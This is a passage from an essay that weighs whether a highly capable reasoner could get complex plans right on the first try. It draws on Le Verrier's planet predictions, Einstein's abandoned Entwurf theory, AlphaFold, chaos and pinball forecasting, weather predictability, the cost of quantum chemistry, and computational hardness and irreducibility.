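Scientists usually have better data than a webcam would provide, because earlier observers chose what to measure. How much a reasoner can work out from such records depends on the problem, as the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's two uses of the same method show.

By the 1840s astronomers had followed Uranus for decades and could not make its path agree with Newton's law. Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked backwards from the deviations to the planet's position and sent the result to the observatory in Berlin. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune there within a degree of the predicted position.

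Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was one of the most successful first tries by pure calculation, but the data identified only part of the answer. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when it is 30, and its mass at about twice the true value. A heavier planet farther out pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one closer in does, so the records could not distinguish well between the two. He got the direction right, which was all Galle needed to find the planet.

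Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier found that the pull of the known planets explained all but 38 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), a figure later astronomers raised to 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and astronomers searched for decades for the new planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

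In 1846 Le Verrier correctly attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unrecognised planet, Neptune. In 1859 he was just as skilled, but he wrongly attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Uranus's motion fit Newton's law once Neptune's pull was included, whereas Mercury's departed from the law itself. Le Verrier could not tell from the size of Mercury's deviation which kind of case he faced. Vulcan was a sensible guess after Neptune, and an ideal reasoner with the same records might have made it too.

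Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects in *LLMs can't jump* that an AI would make a similar choice if it treated discovery as a search for the shortest description of the data. One more planet is a small addition to Newton's theory, while curved geometry complicates the theory before it simplifies anything. Zahavy did not test this on an AI, but he cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the orbits of planets. The model predicted the paths well, but it did not apply Newton's law when they adapted it to predict forces, a question the orbit data had left open.

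In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford named Le Verrier's difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among those they thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and were later accepted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Critics reply that modern science has many more people looking for alternatives, and that some findings, such as the circulation of the blood, have stood for centuries.

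A more capable reasoner would have had an advantage here. Bernhard Riemann had described curved geometries by 1854, so a mind that could generate millions of theories might have included a curved-space theory of gravity among them in 1859. It would have known that Vulcan was only one of several explanations, but it would still have needed someone to look for the planet.

People who can't list millions of theories can reserve some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. But they can't work out what an unknown explanation predicts, so they can't use Bayes' rule to determine how new evidence should change that probability.

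### Einstein's wrong theory

General relativity eventually explained Mercury's path, and Yudkowsky treats its discovery as evidence of how much a person can work out by thinking. In 1919 a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if that year's eclipse observations contradicted his theory. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends the remark in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). Picking one correct hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Einstein must therefore have had at least enough evidence to pick out his equations when he first wrote them down. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough to do that but not enough to trust the theory, so he probably had much more evidence than he needed to find it.

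However, Einstein had already believed a wrong theory on nearly the same evidence. Zahavy recounts that in 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and came very close to the final equations. They rejected this version because they wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. In 1913 they published different equations in a paper known as the *Entwurf*, German for "outline" or "draft".

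That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the new equations to calculate Mercury's motion. The *Entwurf* theory gives an extra 18 arcseconds a century, well short of 43, but Einstein kept the theory for two more years. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn tell the story in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021).

Einstein even grew more confident in the theory. According to Galina Weinstein's *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), he was encouraged when he derived Newton's law from it in a simple case, and when he found an argument that seemed to rule out equations of the kind he later adopted. He had also made an arithmetical error about rotation, which Weinstein thinks he may not have discovered until 1915. By that summer he knew that the theory failed for Mercury and for rotation, and that his proof of its uniqueness was flawed.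 In November he returned to his earlier approach and presented four papers in four weeks, the third with the correct figure for Mercury and the fourth with the final equations. Weinstein notes in *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) that he got the Mercury result by reusing the method he and Besso had worked out for the wrong theory.

This history weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which starts from the fact that Einstein was right. In 1914 Einstein was also confident, and he was wrong. A reader of *Einstein's Arrogance* objected that most theorists believe in their theories and most are mistaken, so Einstein may have been lucky. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein had reasoned from his armchair for years without making a mistake that took more experimental evidence to correct. Yudkowsky accepted a correction from a reader who pointed to the detour of 1913 to 1915 and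 said that Mercury's orbit had helped end it.

But the detour also gives him some support, because Einstein and Grossmann already had the data they needed and went wrong in their reasoning. A reasoner that checked the rejected equations properly could have calculated the 43 arcseconds in 1913 and finished two years sooner, with no new observations.

Yudkowsky also explains in *Einstein's Speed* how so few measurements of gravity could be enough. Einstein used other laws of physics, such as those of electricity and light, to infer what form a new law was likely to take. He also knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, which experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion. His armchair reasoning relied on centuries of careful measurement that a machine with only three frames of an apple would lack.

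Mercury's orbit alone would not have singled out his theory, because several explanations could produce the right figure:

| Explanation | Extra movement of Mercury's perihelion per century | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law with the known planets | None | It left 43 arcseconds unexplained |
| Newton's law with Vulcan (1859) | Any amount, depending on Vulcan's mass and orbit | Astronomers never found the planet |
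| Gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 (Asaph Hall, 1894) | 43 arcseconds, because Hall chose the power to fit | The Moon's motion contradicted it |
| *Entwurf* theory (1913) | 18 arcseconds | Einstein dropped it in 1915 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 arcseconds, with nothing to adjust | It has passed many later tests |

A theory that could have fitted almost any result gains less support from fitting the actual one. Suppose that the hypothetical planet Vulcan could have added anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds per century to Mercury's precession, depending on its mass and orbit, with every figure equally likely. The chance of a figure within half an arcsecond of the observed 43 would then be 1 in 100, whereas general relativity predicts 43. The match would multiply the odds in favour of general relativity by 100, which is between six and seven bits of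 evidence. Someone who had started out thinking Vulcan a thousand times more likely than general relativity would still think it ten times more likely.

A plan needs the data to single out one theory only if the competing theories would lead to different actions. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same path for a falling apple, so someone trying to catch it could use either. The choice matters for satellite navigation, because relativity makes the satellites' clocks gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, and a radio signal travels about 11 kilometres in that time.

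### AlphaFold and the structures behind it

Both sides can point to protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. For decades, people cited predicting a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids as a problem that might be out of reach.

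In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict newly measured protein structures that the organisers kept secret. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. The program ran no experiments of its own and did not simulate the folding.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. These comparisons provide evidence about shape even for proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

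Yudkowsky concludes that sceptics underrate what a reasoner can do with existing data. In the 2022 essay that describes mail-order proteins, he recalled that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and said he heard this less after AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was far from a superintelligence, and publicly available data had been enough to find the answer.

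Sceptics credit the protein-structure program's success to trial and error, since experimenters had spent half a century producing the examples from which it learned. They also point out that it is less accurate when it has less data to draw on, as with proteins that have few known relatives, and that it typically predicts one fixed shape for a molecule that may move between several.

Both conclusions are consistent with AlphaFold's success. The archive and the comparisons between species held enough information to identify the shapes of most natural proteins, and better reasoning then replaced a great many new measurements. Someone who cites AlphaFold as a reason to expect first-try success elsewhere should therefore be able to name the records that would make the answer identifiable there. For a new drug, those records would have to show how similar molecules behave in the human body, not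 only their shapes. No such archive exists for Yudkowsky's microscopic factory.

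## How far ahead the system can be predicted

Even when a reasoner has worked out the right laws from the data, its plan may depend on what those laws will produce weeks or years later. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of this information. It would know the future as certainly as the past. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a faint idea of such an intellect, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

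Laplace's intellect starts from exact data, but a real reasoner has to rely on measurements of limited precision. Small errors at the start can lead to large errors in the forecast, as the French mathematician Henri Poincaré found around 1890 when he studied three bodies that attract one another by gravity. He later gave the example of the weather, where a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point could decide where a cyclone strikes.

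In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw a small error grow in a simple computer model of the weather. To repeat part of a run, he typed in 0.506 where the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other. Scientists call a system chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially.

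In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to Laplace with an argument from chaos. They accept that exact data might give an exact forecast. But in a chaotic system, approximate data give an approximate forecast only for a limited time, and no amount of intelligence can make the data exact. They conclude that some tasks have a "low ceiling" that even a superintelligence could not exceed.

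### What better measurement buys

The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error in a chaotic system grows by a factor of about 2.7. It sets how long a forecast lasts:

prediction time ≈ Lyapunov time × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose a system has a Lyapunov time of one day. Someone measures an object's position to within a millimetre and needs to forecast it to within a metre. The tolerated error is 1,000 times the initial one, and ln(1,000) is 6.9, so the forecast lasts about a week. An instrument a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, days, extending the forecast to about three weeks. Another millionfold improvement would add only 14 more days.

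Lyapunov times vary enormously, so a chaotic system may still be predictable for as long as a plan requires. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but their Lyapunov time is around five million years, and astronomers can reliably forecast eclipses centuries ahead. The formula also assumes that the forecaster has the right laws. A mistake in the laws adds new error throughout the forecast, and chaos magnifies that error too.

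### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) simplifies a pinball machine to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The player launches a ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

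Now compare two launches along parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

1. The two balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point, by an angle of at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the paths separate at twice that angle, or at least 2d/R.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5.

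Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of the next disk, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the game for more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width.

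The uncertainty principle is less strict than that for something as heavy as a pinball. It requires the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in speed to be at least ħ/2m, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass. For an 80-gram ball, the minimum is about 7 × 10⁻³⁴ square metres per second. If the ball moves at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first bounce, ten million times smaller than an atom. Quantum uncertainty therefore determines the path after about 22 bounces rather than 12. Even 12 is a generous limit for a real machine, because the surfaces of its ball and disks are made of jostling atoms.

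| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| Quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | About 22 |

The correction barely affects Heninger's argument, since a ten-millionfold improvement in precision buys only ten more bounces.

### Scanning the table

One reply is that a reasoner could scan a real pinball table instead of learning it by playing. The essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* makes the general argument that once someone knows the structure of an environment, playing around in it provides no further information. For example, a person who has just heard the rules of tic-tac-toe can see without practice that the centre square is a good first move.

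A good scan of a pinball table would show the position of every disk, the slope of the board, the stiffness of the springs and any worn patches. Players learn these lasting features over many games, but the scan would remove most of the uncertainty about them before the first ball. To that extent, the reply is a good argument for first-try success.

But a scan made beforehand can't show the exact speed and position at which the next ball will leave the launcher. Even if the scan locates the disks to within a thousandth of a millimetre, its errors alone will spoil the forecast after about seven bounces. A thousand practice games wouldn't remove these uncertainties either, so a player who skips the practice loses nothing.

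### The weather and the two-week limit

By the Lyapunov formula, better measurement always extends how far ahead one can predict. In 1969 Lorenz argued that for the atmosphere, the extra time might eventually shrink to almost nothing. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large features, such as a storm system, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose errors take 7 days to spread to the largest features from features half their size, and each further halving in size halves the time. A forecaster who measures ever smaller features then gains 7 days, 3.5 days, 1.75 days and so on, which add up to less than 14 days however fine the measurements.

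The usual two-week limit on weather prediction began as a rough estimate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from their finding that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that affect the real limit. Newer simulations that include these processes give limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

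Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a program that learned to forecast from records of past weather. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and did the following for each:

1. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed.
2. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made them, and ran the forecast again.
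3. They repeated this many times, first for a forecast of two days and then for longer ones, up to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times they went on to 32 days.

The changes reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In the longer runs, forecasts for day 15 were about as accurate as ordinary ones for day 5, and they remained useful until day 27 or 28. Vonich and Hakim argue that if Lorenz's limit held at two weeks, no starting state should have led to such good forecasts of the real atmosphere. They suspect that errors in small features affect large features only weakly.

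Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting states, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. A forecaster would not have that information, and they don't claim to know how to do without it. The changes may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the record of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different program, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 per cent at day 4, where the improvement was greatest, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

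Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, studied this problem using forecasts from 36 starting times in 2017. Adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 per cent, and adjusting only the program reduced it by 76 per cent. A better match with past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the program was wrong. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The reduction in GraphCast's error then fell from 79 to 31 per cent, which suggests that much of the earlier gain had come from compensating for GraphCast's faults. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

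GraphCast may also be unsuited to this question. Its grid, with points about 110 kilometres apart, is too coarse to show a single thunderstorm, and it lacks the fast early growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones smooth away noise added to their inputs, so a small disturbance may disappear in them instead of growing. The two-week figure is therefore less certain than it often sounds, but nobody has shown how to forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

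Some things about the weather remain predictable for longer. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a program to forecast the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore the fine detail. The program did about as well as the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures for weeks five and six. Over even longer periods, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable when its particular states are not. They add that in some systems the statistics shift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

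### Avoiding chaos and steering it

Heninger's calculation doesn't support his claim that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own essay explains that professionals do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for a ramp that scores well and brings the ball back to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. The limit on forecasting the ball clearly doesn't limit the score. In the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one reviewer quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired, but gives no evidence for the figure.

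The same objection applies to plans in general. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a capable AI asked for a plan would produce one that doesn't depend on unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made successful planning impossible, it would do so for humans too, and humans plan successfully all the time. AI Impacts itself accepts on its wiki that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

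Defenders of the ceiling can reply that people have already found most of the world's regularities, so a superintelligence would have little but chaos left to work with. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that this would be hard to prove, because a proof would also have to allow for the progress that people expect to make themselves. Still, anyone who proposes a particular plan has to find a predictable route to its goal.

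Sometimes a reasoner can't avoid the chaotic part of a system but can steer it. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this with very small corrections. A chaotic system usually has many unstable repeating motions, and it passes close to each one from time to time. The controller picks one of these motions, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjusts something such as a voltage or a magnetic field to move the system towards it. The controller makes another small adjustment on each cycle. It doesn't need the system's full equations, because past measurements can show how the system behaves near the chosen motion.

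Suppose the player in the pinball example could see the ball to within a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next disk, and the player would then bring it back to one. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. One commenter on Heninger's pinball essay notes that fast control can make up for poor prediction, as in experimental fusion reactors, where simple but very quick controllers hold a turbulent plasma in place.

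Chaos can even help with steering a system, because a small push in the right place has a large effect. NASA used this in the 1980s with ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left. Engineers sent it on a winding path shaped by the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, where small burns greatly changed its course. In 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

The engineers were able to track the spacecraft and correct its course on the way. Other commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* stress that a chaotic system must be steered continually, and that it will soon stop doing what the controller wanted if left alone. Even if some tiny disturbance could prevent a hurricane, someone would have to identify that disturbance to make use of it.

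A plan can therefore succeed only by luck if it needs a chaotic system to be in a particular state many Lyapunov times ahead and allows no correction along the way. A town can't be sure of a dry afternoon when it picks a date next year to open its bridge, but it can build, on the first try, a bridge that will stand in whatever weather arrives that day.

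## Whether the known laws can be computed

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure a starting state exactly. But even with exact data and the right laws, a reasoner may be unable to work out in time what those laws imply. Chemistry is the clearest case. Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, the basic law for the electrons in atoms and molecules, since 1926, but chemists still run experiments, partly because solving the equation exactly takes far too much computing.

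### The cost of simulating electrons

Three numbers give the position of a billiard ball. An electron has no single position, so quantum mechanics describes it with a number for every place where it might be. Suppose a chemist divides the space around a molecule into a coarse grid, with 10 points along each of the three dimensions. The grid has 1,000 points, so one electron needs 1,000 numbers. Electrons repel one another, which means that where one is likely to be depends on where the others are. The chemist therefore needs a number for every combination of positions, and two electrons need a million. For N electrons:

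numbers needed = 10^(3N)

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing the state of these electrons takes 10^84 numbers, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Many of the numbers are repeats because electrons are interchangeable, but more than 10^54 distinct ones remain, which is thousands for every atom in the Earth. A computer would have to store all of these before it could start solving the equation.

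In his Nobel lecture, *Electronic structure of matter* (1999), Kohn called this the "exponential wall". *Many Electrons and the Photon Field* (2021) recounts that he also suggested the full description is not a legitimate concept for more than about 1,000 electrons. *Ground state of many-electron systems based on the action function* (2020) argues that the numbers become increasingly redundant as electrons are added. If so, much of the difficulty comes from how physicists write the state down, and a shorter description could avoid it.

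Density functional theory (DFT), the most widely used method, describes electrons only by their density at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. In principle, the density determines the lowest energy exactly. But the formula for the energy contains a term, the exchange-correlation functional, that accounts for the subtler ways electrons affect one another. Nobody knows this term's exact form, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations.

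How much accuracy they lose depends on the choice. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, compared several approximations with very accurate reference energies. Predicting laboratory results reliably takes errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), a level known as chemical accuracy. Small errors matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the molecules have to cross:

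rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5.

| Approximation | Weighted error over 55 sets of tests (kcal/mol) | Average error in reaction barriers (kcal/mol) | Effect of that barrier error on the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE, simple and cheap | 8.35 | 7.84 | Factor of about 560,000 |
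| B3LYP, long a standard choice | 6.38 | 5.10 | Factor of about 5,500 |
| ωB97M-V, accurate but costlier | 3.23 | 1.33 | Factor of about 9 |
| Skala, machine-learned | 2.80 | 1.75 | Factor of about 19 |

Luise and colleagues at Microsoft built the approximation Skala by training a neural network on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from slower and more accurate calculations. The network therefore gained accuracy from computing rather than from new experiments. On a test of the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its average error was 1.23 kcal/mol for all 200 molecules and 0.92 without the 17 whose electrons have several competing arrangements, a case the training data did not cover. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) adds Skala to a program that chemists also use for liquids and solids.

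Even a method that avoids the exponential wall can be too slow. The computing time for the faster forms of DFT grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes a minute for 100 electrons would take about two years for 10,000. A more accurate method that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, and whose computing time grows with the fourth power, would take 19,000 years for 10,000. *Role of the action function in defining electronic wavefunctions for large systems* (2023) notes that the computing time of some methods grows only in proportion to the number of electrons, but these methods sacrifice some accuracy.

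### A problem reserved for quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the same quantum laws as electrons, so it would not have to write out the exponential list. For years researchers illustrated its promise with a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A common model of the cluster has 113 electrons, and ordinary computers seemed unable to find its lowest energy to chemical accuracy. One earlier calculation had a remaining error of about 63 kcal/mol.

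Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, report that they found it with ordinary computers. They realised that the cluster has a great many competing states, each of which is fairly simple, so that the main difficulty lies in finding the lowest:

1. They identified 35 patterns in which the magnetism of the metal atoms can point up or down. Together these allow at least 78,750 arrangements of the electrons.
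2. They ran hundreds of comparatively cheap calculations and kept the arrangements with the lowest energies.
3. They ranked the remaining candidates again with more accurate methods.
4. For the best two, they pushed two very different methods as far as their computers allowed and extrapolated to the exact answer.

They estimate that the result is correct to about 1 kcal/mol. The result depends on extrapolation, because the lowest energy they reached with a strict guarantee is almost 9 kcal/mol above the extrapolated energy.

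This is good evidence for those who believe in capable reasoners, because a better understanding of the problem made possible a calculation that many people had expected to require a new kind of machine. It is weaker evidence about nitrogenase because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, the model leaves out the motion of the atoms and much of the surrounding protein, and nobody could measure the energy they calculated. They then studied more realistic versions with a simpler method and found that many features of the model remained.

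Quantum computers may help less than people often assume. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) found no evidence so far that they would be exponentially faster across chemistry as a whole. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) estimated costs for seven difficult molecular models. A suitable quantum computer would need between 4 million and 18 million physical qubits, far more than any existing machine has. Even if it cost only $7,000 an hour, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven models. For the seventh, the nitrogenase cluster, which is cheaper depends on the classical method and extrapolation used.

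Koh and colleagues also found a serious error in earlier work on a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. One published energy was too high by about 20 kcal/mol. They showed that calculations of this type can settle on the wrong state and still pass strict tests of whether they have finished. More computing exposed the mistake without an experiment, but a reasoner who had based a first try on the published number would have had no warning.

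### What hardness proofs rule out

Critics of first-try success also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on chemists' current methods. Many prediction and design problems are NP-hard, and every known method for solving them takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. If no faster method exists, a more intelligent reasoner can't find one, so it must accept imperfect answers and test them.

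The standard example is a salesperson who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10^30 different trips. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 140,000 years. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for every list of cities, but nobody has proved it.

*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) applies this reasoning to electrons. It shows how to encode any problem from a very hard class, QMA, by choosing electric and magnetic fields so that the electrons' lowest energy gives the answer. QMA includes all the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and experts think some QMA problems are too hard even for a quantum computer. A fast and sufficiently accurate formula for the missing term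 in DFT would solve every QMA problem, so such a formula probably doesn't exist. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) adds that even with an approximate formula, the calculation remains NP-complete in the worst case.

Yet chemists complete DFT calculations every day. The proofs concern the hardest cases anyone can construct, and the molecules chemists study are seldom among them. Proofs of the traveling salesman problem's difficulty also concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones can be solved. By 2006 mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest.

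A plan may not need the exact answer either. For ordinary distances, a fast method can always find a round trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Schuch and Verstraete write that much lower accuracy than their proof assumes is usually enough. Theorists have proved that perfect chess play on ever larger boards takes exponential time, but *The Structure of Opacity* describes a neural network that plays fast chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. The essay cites the network as evidence that no compact shortcut replaces search, because it was still weaker than the program it learned from. But the result is more hopeful for someone who only has to beat a grandmaster.

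Designers can also choose problems that are easy to solve. Engineers build digital chips so that every switch restores its signal to a clear 0 or 1, which lets them work out what a chip with billions of switches will compute without tracking individual electrons. Most natural proteins fold quickly because evolution selected against chains that took too long to fold for cells to use them. Finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models, but AlphaFold needs to predict only the shapes of chains like those found in nature.

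The argument from hardness is strongest when someone has made the problem hard on purpose. A good encryption program picks its keys at random, and as far as anyone knows, nearly all of those keys are infeasible to find. A plan that depends on breaking that encryption will probably fail, however capable the planner is. For an ordinary engineering goal, a critic would have to show that every workable design leads to a hard case, and a defender would have to produce a workable design that doesn't.

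### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has proposed a different limit. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step. Astronomers don't have to do this for a planet, because they can calculate where it will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between.

His examples are cellular automata. One of them, rule 110, is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

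```
0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1 1
0 1 1 0 1
1 1 1 1 1
```

After a few hundred steps, rule 110 produces an intricate mixture of regular stripes and moving shapes. Mathematicians have proved that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. A large shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up every computer program, which is impossible. Wolfram suspects that many natural systems also lack such a shortcut, but for most of them nobody has proved it.

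An irreducible process may still be predictable in practice. If a machine takes one step every second and a computer can simulate a million steps a second, the computer can predict the machine's next eleven days in one second. Irreducibility only prevents the computer from calculating fewer steps than the machine takes. It becomes a serious obstacle when simulating each step takes a great deal of computation, as with electrons.

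Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), reply that people seldom want every detail. They looked for coarse descriptions of cellular automata in three steps:

1. Group the cells into blocks of a fixed size.
2. Replace each block with one symbol, which throws away some of the information.
3. Look for a rule that carries the symbols forward correctly, so that simplifying the row first and then running the new rule gives the same result as running the old rule and simplifying afterwards.

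Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The blocks follow a simple rule, in which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A row of nine blocks marked 1 therefore shrinks to seven, then five, three, one and none. Anyone can predict when it will vanish without tracking the disorder around it.

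They found some kind of coarse description for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. They found none for the other 16, including the well-known rule 30, and could not tell whether none exists or their computers were too slow to find one.

Their result refutes the idea that an irreducible system must be unpredictable at every scale, but it is of limited use to a planner. Rule 146 has not been proved irreducible. Rule 110 has, but the fully predictable description they found for it contains almost no information. It tracks a five-cell pattern, 01010, that the rule never produces, so it correctly predicts that the pattern will be absent after the first step. A planner still needs to know whether the particular feature the plan depends on has a simple coarse description.

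Many features of physical systems can be calculated even when the motion of the individual parts can't be predicted. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure on the window is still easy to calculate, because it depends on the average effect of an enormous number of molecules.

### Questions about one's own answer

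Wolpert's proof that no device can be infallible applies to computers of any speed, and even to an imaginary machine that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. The computer in his example fails because it is in effect answering the question "Will your answer to this question be no?"

Another computer next to the first could easily answer the question. Wolpert proves that for any single question about the universe, some device could answer it correctly. But his earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, concludes that no universe can contain two infallible scientists. Suppose Ann must say whether Bob will write yes, while Bob must say whether Ann will write no. If Bob writes yes, Ann has to write yes to be right, and then Bob is wrong. If Bob writes no, Ann has to write no to be right, and Bob is wrong again.

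This could matter to two rivals who each base a plan on predicting the other, but not to someone who wants to know whether a molecule will bind to a protein, because the prediction doesn't affect the binding.

### Stacking simulations from atoms to societies

Some people who expect a superintelligence to make almost no mistakes propose that it could build its predictions in layers. It would simulate atoms accurately, use the results to make a model of molecules that takes less computation, use that to model cells, and continue up to people and whole societies.

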